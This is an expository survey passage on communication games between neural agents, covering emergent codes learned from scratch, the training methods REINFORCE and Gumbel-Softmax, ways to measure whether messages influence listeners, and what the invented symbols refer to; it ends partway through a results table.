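# Communication games between neural agents: codes invented from scratch and the fine-tuning of pre-trained language models

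## What is a communication game, and what do the players know at the start?

A communication game is a task in which one player has information that another needs, and the players earn a reward based on how well they use messages to solve it. In this research the players are neural networks, which are programs that turn inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time. One network, the speaker, observes something, such as a photograph or a list of properties, and produces a message. Another network, the listener, receives the message and has to act on it. Some researchers start with networks that have no language and study the code the pair develops, called an emergent code. Others start with a model that has already learned a human language from text and use the game to train it further.

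*Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter for linguists, describes a round as follows. The speaker and listener each receive an observation. The speaker turns its observation into a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The listener combines the message with its own observation and acts. Each player then receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts both players' weights. In most of these games both players get the same score, 1 if the listener's action was right and 0 if it was wrong. The symbols have no meaning before play begins and acquire one through it, which is what Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) mean by "emergent" in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*.

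Discrete symbols also keep the two players separate. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that if the speaker could send a list of real numbers instead, the training signal would flow directly from the listener's weights into the speaker's, and the two networks would amount to one large one. With discrete symbols, each player has to treat the other as part of its environment, much as people do.

### Kinds of game

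In a reference game, the listener must pick the speaker's target out of several candidates; the wrong candidates are called distractors. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built an early version for deep networks. Each round uses photographs of two everyday things, drawn from 463 concepts such as cat, apple and car, and one photograph is the target. The speaker sees both photographs, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener sees the same photographs in random order and picks one without being told which is the target. In many other versions the speaker sees only the target, so it cannot fit its message to the distractors.

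In a reconstruction game, the listener sees no candidates and must reproduce the object's properties from the message alone. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, used objects with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and counted a round as a success only if the listener's output matched the input. They preferred this design because the codes that arise in reference games depend on the number of distractors and how the experimenter chooses them.

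A reconstruction game is a reference game in which every possible object is a candidate, as Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) observe in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization in a Referential Game*. The two games usually also differ in their feedback. Anand and colleagues' players learn only whether the pick was right, which is one bit per round. Chaabouni and colleagues trained their listener by comparing its output with the true object attribute by attribute, which gives far more information.

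Communication is the whole point of both games, and Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, separates them from games in which messages only help with another task. In a negotiation game the players value a set of items differently, talk over several turns and then trade, so their interests coincide only in part and a player may gain by misleading the other. In a navigation game the players act in a simulated space, and typically the speaker sees the whole map and must direct a listener who sees only its own part. These settings are closer to what people use language for, but they are harder to interpret. A pair cannot do better than chance at a reference game without some kind of code, but a navigating pair may do well while ignoring the messages. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that even a drop in score after the experimenter removes the channel does not prove that the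 messages carried information, since the channel's extra network capacity may have helped learning by itself.

### Four objects, two symbols

A small reconstruction game shows most of the structure. It has four equally likely objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The vocabulary has two symbols, *a* and *b*, and every message is two symbols long, so there are four possible messages: *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*.

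A speaker with a fixed rule assigns one of four messages to each of the four objects, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible assignments. The listener can always succeed only if every object has a different message. The red circle can then have any of the four messages, the red square any of the remaining three, the blue circle either of the remaining two, and the blue square only the last, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 assignments. Here are two of those 24 and one of the other 232.

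| Object | Orderly code | Scrambled code | Colour-only code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | *aa* | *aa* | *aa* |
| red square | *ab* | *ab* | *aa* |
| blue circle | *ba* | *bb* | *bb* |
| blue square | *bb* | *ba* | *bb* |

With the colour-only code, the listener has to guess the shape, so the pair can score at most 50%. In general, the best possible score is the number of different messages used divided by four. Of the 232 imperfect assignments, 144 use three messages (at most 75%), 84 use two (50%), and 4 use the same message for everything (25%).

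Success depends on the listener as well as the speaker. The listener also has 256 possible rules, from messages to objects, so there are 65,536 pairs of rules, of which exactly 24 always win. If a speaker with the orderly code is paired with a listener trained on the scrambled one, they succeed on every red object and fail on every blue one, although each would be perfect with its own partner. All 24 winning pairs earn a reward of 1 in every round, so the reward does not favour one over another. Some of them are compositional, which means that the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement, and some are not.

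Philosophers have long used nearly the same example. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025), a professor wears a dress or a suit, in red or blue, and two speakers each send one of two signals. The players succeed only if each pair of signals picks out exactly one of the four outfits, and again several codes do this equally well.

Some of the bad arrangements are stable too. Suppose the speaker sends *aa* whatever it sees and the listener always answers "red circle". They win one round in four. The speaker can't improve this by changing its rule alone, because the listener ignores the message, and neither can the listener, because the message carries no information. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, note that it is as much an equilibrium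 as a working code is. The pair may therefore not find a working code, even though both would benefit from one.

The same objects also show why a reference game is easier than a reconstruction game. If a pair uses the colour-only code and the listener sees the target and one random distractor, the distractor has the target's colour one time in three. The listener then guesses right half the time, so the pair wins 5 rounds in 6. With two distractors it wins 2 in 3, and with all three it is back to 1 in 2. A pair can therefore score well against few distractors with a code that leaves out half the information about the target.

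### How many messages there are

A vocabulary of |V| symbols and a fixed message length of L allow |V|^L different messages, because each of the L positions can hold any of the |V| symbols. If the speaker may stop early, shorter messages add to this total. Rita and colleagues print the formula in reverse, as L^|V|. Both versions give 2² = 4 in the four-object game, but they usually differ. For example, one of the games of Anand and colleagues has 4,096 objects and messages of twelve symbols from a vocabulary of two. The correct formula gives 2¹² = 4,096 messages, one for each object, while the reversed one gives 12² = 144, too few to distinguish all the objects.

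Every object can have its own message only if there are at least as many messages as objects, but even then the messages may be too short to describe each part of an object separately. In their other game, Anand and colleagues have 216 objects, each a string of three letters with six possible values, and 2⁸ = 256 messages. Giving each letter its own block of the message would take three symbols per letter, or nine in all, but a message has only eight. A perfect code therefore has to encode the object as a whole, for instance by treating the string as one number. Networks that learn through play also seem to need many more messages than objects. For input sets of 625 objects or more, Chaabouni and colleagues found that the smallest channel with which their players converged offered, on average, 5.9 times as many messages as objects.

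### Policies, rewards and bits

The rules in the four-object game were fixed tables. A network's rule is usually a matter of probabilities, and the name for it is a policy: for each situation, a probability for each available action. Write π(m | x) for the probability that the speaker sends message m on seeing object x, and ρ(y | m) for the probability that the listener answers y on receiving m. If object x comes up with probability p(x), the expected reward in a reconstruction game is

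E[R] = Σₓ p(x) Σₘ π(m | x) Σᵧ ρ(y | m) R(x, y),

where R(x, y) is 1 if y = x and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a higher expected reward: the agent acts, receives a score, and the procedure makes actions that scored well more probable. It needs no worked examples of the right behaviour, which is why it suits the speaker, for whom there is no right message to copy.

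For the listener, by contrast, the experimenter knows which object was correct, so researchers can use cross-entropy, a penalty that depends on how much probability a prediction gave to the correct answer. In bits, it is the average of −log₂ q, where q is that probability. The penalty is 2 bits if the listener gives the right object a probability of 1/4, 1 bit if it gives it 1/2, and zero if it is certain and correct.

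Entropy measures uncertainty: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. Four equally likely objects have an entropy of 2 bits. A message of two symbols from a vocabulary of two can carry at most 2 bits, so the speaker needs all four possible messages to distinguish the objects. The speaker's policy also has an entropy, which is high when the speaker still tries many different messages for a given object and zero when it always sends the same one.

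The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q. It is the sum of P log₂(P/Q) over the outcomes. Freeborn uses it to measure how much the listener learns from a message. Before any message, each of the four objects has probability 1/4. After *aa* in the orderly code, the red circle has probability 1, a divergence of 2 bits. After *aa* in the colour-only code, two objects remain at 1/2 each, a divergence of 1 bit. KL divergence can also measure how much further training has changed a model's choice of words.

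### From Lewis to language models

The game comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how words can have their meanings by convention when nobody ever met to agree on them. Bertrand Russell had already pointed out that people without language could not have held a meeting to choose their words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that a convention in Lewis's sense is a regularity that needs no explicit agreement and has alternatives that would have served equally well, such as driving on the left. The 24 perfect codes are alternatives of this kind. Lewis's own illustration was Paul Revere's lantern code, one if by land and two if by sea. The sexton of the Old North Church can see the British coming but cannot organise the defence, so he signals to Revere, who can organise it but sees only the lanterns.

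Lewis assumed rational players with beliefs about one another. Brian Skyrms, in work from 1996 onwards, dropped that assumption and showed that natural selection or simple trial and error can also produce such codes. Without this result, games between neural networks would have little to do with Lewis. The players must still have broadly shared interests. Smaldino (2024) writes in *Signaling* that when they do, signals that start out unconnected to states of the world can become reliably tied to them.

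Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1990s, mostly to study where human language came from. Luc Steels had robots play what he called language games. *The Talking Heads Experiment* (Steels, 2015) recounts an experiment from 1999 to 2001 in which software agents moved over the internet between robot bodies in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo and other cities and built up a new shared vocabulary for the scenes in front of them. This vocabulary bore little resemblance to natural language, according to *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016). Simon Kirby used simulations to study what happens to a language as it passes from one generation to the next. In a model from 2000, new members of a population learn from older ones, who eventually die, and compositional communication can arise without any biological evolution. This work became the study of iterated learning,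 in which each learner picks up the language from a limited sample of the previous learner's output.

Researchers largely hand-built the agents in these simulations for the question they were studying. In 2016 and 2017, several groups replaced them with general-purpose deep networks. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) names these groups as Foerster and colleagues, Lazaridou and colleagues, Havrylov and Titov, and Mordatch and Abbeel. The players could now look at real photographs, and Havrylov and Titov let the speaker send strings of symbols, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues had allowed only one symbol. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, dates the surge in this research to 2016–2018.

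Part of the motive was practical. Lazaridou and colleagues argued that a network that only reads text learns the statistics of language but not how to use it to get things done with other people. That was a fair description of the chatbots available at the time, but models that first learn from text and then improve through reinforcement learning now converse fluently and carry out long tasks. Baroni, Dessì and Lazaridou (2022) reported in *Emergent Language-Based Coordination In Deep Multi-Agent Systems* that the emphasis was moving from small networks that develop a code from scratch to large pre-trained models that interact through something like language.

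### Random weights, or a language already learned

A from-scratch agent begins with random weights in the parts that produce and interpret messages, and those parts have never processed human text. Its first messages are arbitrary, and its partner's first answers are no better than chance, which is one in four in the four-object game. Lazaridou and colleagues call such players "blank slates", which is true of their language but not of their vision. Their players received each photograph as the output of an image-recognition network that had already learned to sort pictures into human categories, and Rita and colleagues recommend such ready-made vision components for games with natural images. When a code invented "from scratch" separates animals from tools, the image-recognition network may be partly responsible.

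A pre-trained agent starts from a language model, a network that predicts the next word (or fragment of a word) from the words before it. The model learns to do this during pre-training, a long initial stage of training on a large body of human text. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training that starts from the resulting weights and has a narrower aim, in this case success in a communication game. A pre-trained model can call a red circle "red circle" before the first round, and another model or a person can understand it. English already gives the players a shared code, so they don't have to settle on one of many equally good codes.

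The reward, however, doesn't depend on whether the messages are good English, just as it didn't depend on which of the 24 codes the players chose. Players can therefore shift to a private usage that wins at least as many rounds, and the loss of grammar or word meaning that can follow is called language drift. Detecting it requires a measure separate from the game. One common choice is BLEU, devised for machine translation, which counts how many of the short word sequences in a model's output (usually one to four words long) also occur in a reference text written by a person, and penalizes output that is too short. A low score can mean that the output is bad English or that it is good English worded differently from the reference.

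Reviewers disagree about whether the two starting points belong to one subject. Boldt and Mortensen exclude the tuning of human-language agents from their review, arguing that such work aims to improve performance in a human language rather than to study how a communication system arises. Brandizzi treats the two as halves of the same field, one centred on machines and the other on people. The methods overlap almost completely, which supports Brandizzi's view, but applying a result from one half to the other still requires argument, because inventing words is a different problem from preserving existing ones.

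What the players know at the start and what language they use are separate choices. In the experiment of Anand and colleagues, the players are two pre-trained large language models from different providers. They are already fluent, but they must invent a code because they can write messages only in a small alphabet of meaningless symbols that shares nothing with the labels of the objects. Their weights never change. Instead, an optimiser rewrites each model's prompt (its instructions) between rounds, based on that model's own record of successes and failures. When the models succeed, their code is written in their prompts in plain text.

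## How do randomly initialised networks learn a shared code?

From-scratch agents learn a code by playing many thousands of rounds and changing their weights a little after each batch. Ordinary machine learning methods work for the listener, but the speaker is harder to train because its output is a string of discrete symbols, and backpropagation can't pass gradients through discrete symbols.

### One round of a visual reference game

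Rita and colleagues describe a standard design for a reference game with photographs. A round has six steps.

1. The speaker receives the target photograph. Its image encoder, a network built for pictures, turns the pixels into a vector, which is a list of numbers (often two to four thousand of them).
2. The speaker's message generator starts from this vector. It gives every symbol in the vocabulary a probability, draws one symbol at random according to those probabilities, takes that symbol into account, and draws the next. It stops at the maximum length or when it draws a special end symbol.
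3. The listener's message reader takes in the symbols one by one and turns the whole message into a vector.
4. The listener's own image encoder turns each candidate photograph into a vector of the same length. The listener scores each candidate by its dot product with the message vector: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The listener then draws a candidate.
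5. Both players receive the same reward, 1 or 0.
6. After a batch of such rounds, typically 512 or 1,024, the training procedure updates the weights of both players.

### Why the symbols block the gradient

Training a network requires a loss, a number that is higher the worse the network did. The training procedure computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working backwards through the network one operation at a time. This requires every operation to respond smoothly to small changes in its input.

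Drawing a symbol leaves no useful gradient to pass back to the speaker. Suppose the speaker gives *a* a probability of 0.60 and *b* 0.40, and draws *a*. If a small change in the weights raised the probability of *a* to 0.61, the listener would still receive *a* and the loss would stay the same, so the gradient is zero. A change that turned the *a* into a *b* would make the message jump from one symbol to the other, so there is no slope at that point either.

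The listener doesn't have this problem, because the message is its input and the error only has to travel back through its own weights. For games of one message and one action, Rita and colleagues therefore suggest training the listener with cross-entropy and only the speaker by trial and error. Training both players by trial and error works for any game, but it is less stable.

### REINFORCE

The older way round the block is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It was by far the most popular method in this field when Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, reviewed it. It treats the listener as a black box that returns a score. The speaker's expected reward on seeing x is J = Σₘ π(m | x) R(m), where R(m) is the average reward that message m earns. Only π depends on the speaker's weights, and ∇π = π ∇log π, so

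∇J = Σₘ π(m | x) R(m) ∇log π(m | x).

This is an average over the messages the speaker actually sends, so the procedure can estimate it by playing rounds, and it never has to differentiate the message or the reward. In practice researchers add two terms and use

(R − B) ∇log π(m | x) + λ ∇H(π(· | x)).

B is the baseline, usually the average reward over the batch or over recent rounds. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and so Σ π ∇log π = 0, but the estimates scatter less. H is the entropy of the speaker's policy and λ a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments of Lowe and colleagues. This entropy bonus pays the speaker for continuing to try different messages, so that it doesn't settle on the first one that happens to work. (Rita and colleagues print the matching formula as a loss without minus signs. It is really a quantity to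 maximise, so a program that minimises its loss needs the opposite sign.)

One update can be done by hand. A speaker in the four-object game sees the red circle and gives each of the four messages a probability of 0.25. It draws *ab*, the listener answers "red circle", and the reward is 1. The baseline is 0.25, the score from guessing. The network produces its probabilities by applying softmax to four numbers called logits. For softmax, the derivative of log π(*ab*) is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 with respect to the logit of *ab* and −0.25 with respect to each of the others. Multiplying by R − B = 0.75 gives the gradients:

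| Outcome of the round | Logit of the message sent | Each other logit |
|---|---|---|
| Won (reward 1) | +0.5625 | −0.1875 |
| Lost (reward 0) | −0.1875 | +0.0625 |

With a step size of 1, a win raises the probability of *ab* from 0.25 to about 0.41 and lowers the others to about 0.20. The entropy bonus adds nothing to this first update, because four equal probabilities have the highest possible entropy. Without the baseline, a lost round would produce no update.

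The weakness of the method is noise, because the speaker learns only whether the whole message won or lost, not which symbols helped. With a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of up to 14 symbols, there are 10⁵⁶ full-length messages, and the speaker will try only a tiny fraction of them.

### The straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator

The other way round the block is to replace the random draw by something smooth during training. First, the program draws a noise value gₖ = −log(−log uₖ) for each symbol k, where uₖ is a random number between 0 and 1. If it then picks the symbol with the largest log pₖ + gₖ, the result is an exact draw from the speaker's probabilities p. All the randomness is now in the noise, which does not depend on the weights. The only step that isn't smooth is picking the largest value, and softmax can stand in for it:

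w̃ₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The result is a blend of symbols, and a lower temperature τ brings it closer to a single symbol. If four equally likely symbols receive noise values of 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the share of the first symbol is 0.999 at τ = 0.1, 0.47 at τ = 1 and 0.27 at τ = 10, which is close to an even mixture.

A blend can carry far more information than a symbol. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, found that agents trained on blends lost up to 20% of their success rate when they had to use real symbols. The straight-through version prevents this by sending the listener the single symbol with the largest value and treating the message as a blend only during backpropagation. The temperature then affects the gradient but not the message. At a low temperature, the blend is close to a single symbol, but the gradient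 is almost zero nearly everywhere. Raising the temperature strengthens the gradient but makes the blend a poorer approximation of the real choice. Among fixed temperatures, Havrylov and Titov found that 1.2 worked best.

The speaker's gradient is computed for an approximation of the message it sent, so the estimate is biased. Havrylov and Titov compared the estimated gradient with the true one. After 400 updates, the angle between the two was acute more than 99% of the time, so the updates almost always went in a useful direction.

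The estimator also assumes much more about the listener than REINFORCE does. The error has to travel back through the listener's network to reach the speaker, so the procedure needs the listener's weights, and every operation in the listener must be differentiable. This rules out a human listener, or a model that the experimenter can only query. It is also an odd account of how language arose, since the error passes between the players "as if they were mentally connected", in the words of Rita and colleagues. Havrylov and Titov object instead that REINFORCE throws away information that the experimenter has. Theirs is the better argument for someone who only wants a working code, but it doesn't justify using the estimator to simulate how people came to talk.

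### The first deep-learning experiments

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two training methods, only one of which passes gradients between agents. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), which does not, each agent learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each possible message and usually sends the one with the highest estimate. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), an agent sends a real number during training, with random noise added and the result squeezed between 0 and 1, and the gradient of the receiver's error passes back to the sender. After training, each message is rounded to a single bit, which loses little because the noise pushes the numbers towards the two extremes.

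One of their tasks came from a riddle in which a warden brings prisoners one at a time, at random, to a room with a light switch. If a prisoner correctly announces that everyone has been there, all go free; if the announcement is wrong, all die. Each visitor can use the switch to leave a one-bit message for the next. With three prisoners, both methods found the best possible policy within 5,000 episodes. With four prisoners, each has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies. DIAL did best when all prisoners used copies of one network, while RIAL with a separate network for each prisoner did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits, and RIAL failed to learn the task.

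Lazaridou and colleagues trained both players in their two-photograph game with REINFORCE. After 50,000 training games, they tested the players on 10,000 new ones, and every pair chose correctly in 99% or 100% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. But the number of symbols used varied with the speaker's architecture. A speaker with a general-purpose architecture used only 2 symbols, even when it had 100 available. A speaker whose layers compared the two photographs feature by feature used all 10 symbols when it had 10, and 38 or 58 when it had 100. A nearly perfect score in such an easy game is therefore a poor measure of how rich the code is.

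Havrylov and Titov made the game harder. Their listener chose among 128 photographs of everyday scenes, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time, and their speaker saw only the target. Messages could be up to 14 symbols long, from a vocabulary of 10,000. With the straight-through estimator, the agents succeeded 95.65% of the time after 27,600 updates. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and led to less successful codes, but it did better when messages were a single symbol long. Havrylov and Titov suggest that an unbiased gradient estimate matters more than a low-variance one when the space of messages is that small. With the straight-through estimator, longer messages also made learning faster, although they greatly increased the number of possible messages.

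Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, gave the agents bodies, as particles that move on a plane among coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark, and can utter one of 20 symbols at each step. Each agent sees the plane from its own randomly rotated point of view, so it can't refer to a place by its coordinates. Mordatch and Abbeel made the simulated physics differentiable and used Gumbel-Softmax (at a temperature of 1) for the symbols, so the error could flow back through the whole episode. On test episodes the agents' average reward, where zero is best, was −0.392 when they could communicate and −0.920 when they couldn't.

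### Where the vision comes from

Havrylov and Titov, like Lazaridou and colleagues, gave their agents the frozen outputs of a pre-trained image-recognition network. This speeds up training and lets the experimenter study only the code. However, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) point out in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* that such a system depends on the large set of human-labelled images used to train that network. Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input*, had agents learn to see and communicate at the same time, but only with simple computer-generated images of coloured shapes.

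Dessì and colleagues trained both players' image encoders through the game itself, on 1.3 million natural photographs from 1,000 categories. The speaker sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048, and the listener chooses among 128 photographs. They noticed that this is very close to contrastive learning, a way to train vision networks without labels. In a well-known version called SimCLR, the program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours. It then trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and to give different photographs dissimilar ones. The loss in the game has the same form:

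loss = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) ],

where s₁ is the similarity between the message's vector and the target's, the sum runs over all 128 candidates, and τ is again a temperature, separate from the one in Gumbel-Softmax. A listener that gives every candidate the same score has a loss of log₂ 128 = 7 bits. The distractors do the work of the "different photographs" in SimCLR. The main differences are that SimCLR's two branches exchange vectors instead of symbols, and are copies of one network, whereas speaker and listener have separate jobs.

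With altered copies of each photograph, as in SimCLR, the pair chose correctly 81.5% of the time on new photographs from the training categories and 72.0% on photographs from unseen categories. Dessì and colleagues then froze the speaker's encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories. It was right 59.0% of the time, against 60.6% for SimCLR and 76.5% for a network trained on human labels. The game therefore trains a vision encoder about as well as a method designed for that purpose. The benefit probably comes from learning to tell images apart rather than from communication, since SimCLR achieves a similar result without messages.

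Without the altered copies, the players' score in the game rose to 91.2%, but a classifier built on their encoder was right less than 5% of the time. The players won by relying on low-level details of the images and hardly at all on the objects in them, so the higher game score did not mean a better encoder.

### Why agents often fail to start communicating

Untrained players start close to the equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. If the listener guesses, every message in the worked example wins a quarter of the time. The average gradient for the message sent is then 0.25 × 0.5625 − 0.75 × 0.1875 = 0, so on average the speaker's policy doesn't change. Learning usually gets started because random weights are never perfectly neutral. Some messages do slightly better for some objects, and training can build on that, though it may fail to. Foerster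 and colleagues point out that a speaker which happens to send a useful message gets no reward if the listener misreads it, which makes the speaker less likely to send it again.

Foerster and colleagues use a simplified version of one of their digit games to show how passing gradients between agents helps. Two agents each see a random bit. One can send a one-bit message, and the other chooses an action that earns +1 or −1 depending on both random bits. Until the agents share a code, the average reward for every message is zero, and so is the average learning signal in RIAL. In DIAL the gradient also depends on what the listener saw and did in that round, so the positive and negative rounds no longer cancel.

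When agents can also move or take other actions, a different obstacle arises, because they can often do passably without a code. Lowe and colleagues studied this in matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and a table gives the payoff to each. Before acting, the agents can exchange symbols, which don't directly affect the payoffs. When the table stayed the same from round to round, agents trained with REINFORCE never learned to communicate, whichever table the researchers tried. If the agents' interests partly overlapped, each settled on a single action. Adapting to the partner's usual action was easier than developing a code to announce it.

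Mordatch and Abbeel's agents had similar alternatives. Without a communication channel, they went to the midpoint of all the landmarks, a fair compromise when they didn't know which one was the goal. When they could see one another but not speak, they learned to point by looking, to lead the way, or, if the partner couldn't see, to push it to the right place. To keep training from settling on such partial solutions in more complex settings, Mordatch and Abbeel gave the agents an extra reward for predicting one another's goals, which encourages messages that reveal them. Foerster and colleagues instead shared one network among all agents, so that each had the same habits as its partner from the start. Both methods push the agents towards communication in a way the task itself does not, and researchers studying when communication arises naturally have to account for this.

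### How to tell whether the messages matter

Communication needs a speaker whose messages depend on what it saw or is about to do, and a listener whose behaviour depends on those messages. Lowe and colleagues call these positive signalling and positive listening, and showed that agents can have the first without the second. They returned to matrix games, this time with a new random payoff table each round, and the messages now appeared to carry information. They measured speaker consistency, which is how much knowing an agent's message reduces uncertainty about its own next action (the mutual information between the two). It was 0.20 in games with two actions and 0.54 in games with eight, and close to zero for random messages.

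The researchers then trained new agents in the same games but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. Speaker consistency hardly changed, at 0.20 and 0.60, and neither did the rewards (1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones in the two-action games). The apparent signals came from the network design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the two were correlated whether or not the other agent used the message. With separate networks for actions and messages, the correlation almost disappeared. The agents also had little reason to use the messages, since both could see the whole payoff table and the messages added almost no information.

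Lowe and colleagues recommend an experiment on the listener instead. For a given round, the tester holds everything else fixed, feeds the listener each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. The causal influence of communication (CIC) is the mutual information between message and action in that round, averaged over many rounds:

CIC = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)].

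Here p(m) is the speaker's probability of sending m, p(a | m) is the listener's probability of action a on receiving m, and p(a) is the average of p(a | m) over messages. In the four-object game with equally likely messages, a listener that follows the orderly code has a CIC of 2 bits, and one that always answers "red circle" has a CIC of zero. In the random-table games, CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of two-action rounds and 99.9% of eight-action rounds. But CIC is also zero whenever the speaker always sends the same message for a given observation, however closely the listener follows messages. Weighting all messages equally avoids this problem.

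Other tests are weaker. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by how well a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. But a message and an action may both reflect the same situation, so the prediction can succeed even if the message had no influence. Cutting the channel after training is also unreliable, because networks often fail on unfamiliar input, and a missing message is unfamiliar even if messages never carried information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it, but Lazaridou and Baroni's objection about extra network capacity still applies to that comparison. Training with scrambled messages avoids this problem, because the network stays the same size and loses only the information in the messages.

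*Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) combined several of these tests in games where two agents both move and talk. In its version of Pong, the agents must keep two balls from getting past them, and in Collectors they must reach targets before a countdown ends. A miss ends the episode. Neither agent can see the other, so a message could supply information they lack, unlike in the matrix games. Agents trained with a communication channel reached rewards of over 100 in Pong and up to 40 in Collectors, compared with about 25 and 10 for agents trained without one.

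To find out when the messages mattered, Wolff and colleagues replaced the incoming message at each step with every alternative and measured the KL divergence between the agent's original and altered action probabilities. The message made almost no difference at most steps but a large difference at certain steps. They then replaced the messages with noise at only the sensitive steps, at only the other steps, or at every step. The table gives the average episode length for agents with one-symbol messages.

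| Game | Real messages | Noise at insensitive steps | Noise at sensitive steps | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
| Collectors | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

Noise at the sensitive steps hurt performance as much as noise throughout, and noise at the other steps had little or no effect. The agents had learned to act on messages only when they needed to coordinate, although sending messages carried no penalty and the reward did not encourage them to be sparing. Because noise can mislead an agent, the drop in performance measures how much the agents relied on the channel. Comparing them with agents trained without a channel is a better measure of how much it helped. A larger channel did not improve performance. In Collectors, agents with four-symbol messages lasted only 99.4 steps even with real messages, probably because the extra symbols gave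 them more possible actions to explore.

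## What do the invented messages refer to?

An experimenter may not know what the messages refer to, even if the listener acts on every one. In the two-photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, agents can win with only two symbols, one for the brighter picture and one for the darker. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a strategy like this, which compares the average intensity of the pixels. It would work on almost any pair of photographs, and neither symbol would refer to cats, apples or cars. Lazaridou and colleagues had at first interpreted one of their codes in more human terms, as a noisy division into living and non-living things.

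### Success on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt this game and examined how the players' networks represented the photographs. They computed the similarity of every pair of photographs in each network's internal vectors, then correlated these similarities between networks. A correlation of 1 means that two networks represent the same pairs as similar. Of 100 pairs of players, 96 learned to communicate. In those 96, speaker and listener correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with the image-recognition network that supplied their input. The four pairs that failed stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the speaker, 0.42 for the listener), so learning to communicate pulled the players away from the human categories in their input. From the input to the speaker, the similarity of two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, and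 that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Photographs of the same concept moved apart. This rules out a harmless explanation, that the players stopped distinguishing one dog from another because they only ever had to tell different concepts apart. That would have moved the photographs closer together.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with vectors of random numbers. Players trained on photographs still won 95% of rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second version of the game, the speaker and listener saw different photographs of the same two concepts, which should make pixel comparisons useless. Only 19 of 100 pairs learned this version, and the best of them won 83% of rounds with new photographs and 87% with random vectors.

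A high score on photographs of 463 kinds of thing is therefore no evidence that the players have symbols for those kinds. They may still use objects when objects are present, since a code could draw on several features and work when only one is available. Bouchacourt and Baroni also showed the speaker 1,000 pairs of noise vectors, with each member of the pair as the target in turn. The speaker's preferred symbol changed with the target for more than 99% of pairs, which they take as a sign that it compares the two inputs instead of naming one. But a speaker with a separate name for every input would give the same result. Changing only the distractor would distinguish comparing from naming.

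### What the encoder and the game contribute

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, describe such codes as hashes, short strings that identify a file without describing it. They used Havrylov and Titov's game with 128 candidates, which were small photographs from ten classes of object. To see how much a message depends on the class, they counted how many of the listener's five highest-ranked candidates were of the same class as the target. A message that named only the class would give a count of 5. Mihai and Hare put the count for a perfect hash at about 1, but four other images picked at random from ten classes add 0.4 on average, so 1.4 is the better floor.

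| Image encoder | Correct picks, same photograph | Same class in top five | Correct picks, altered copies | Same class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on labelled photographs, fixed | 90% | 1.86 | 48% | 2.14 |
| Random weights, fixed | 93% | 1.69 | 42% | 1.68 |
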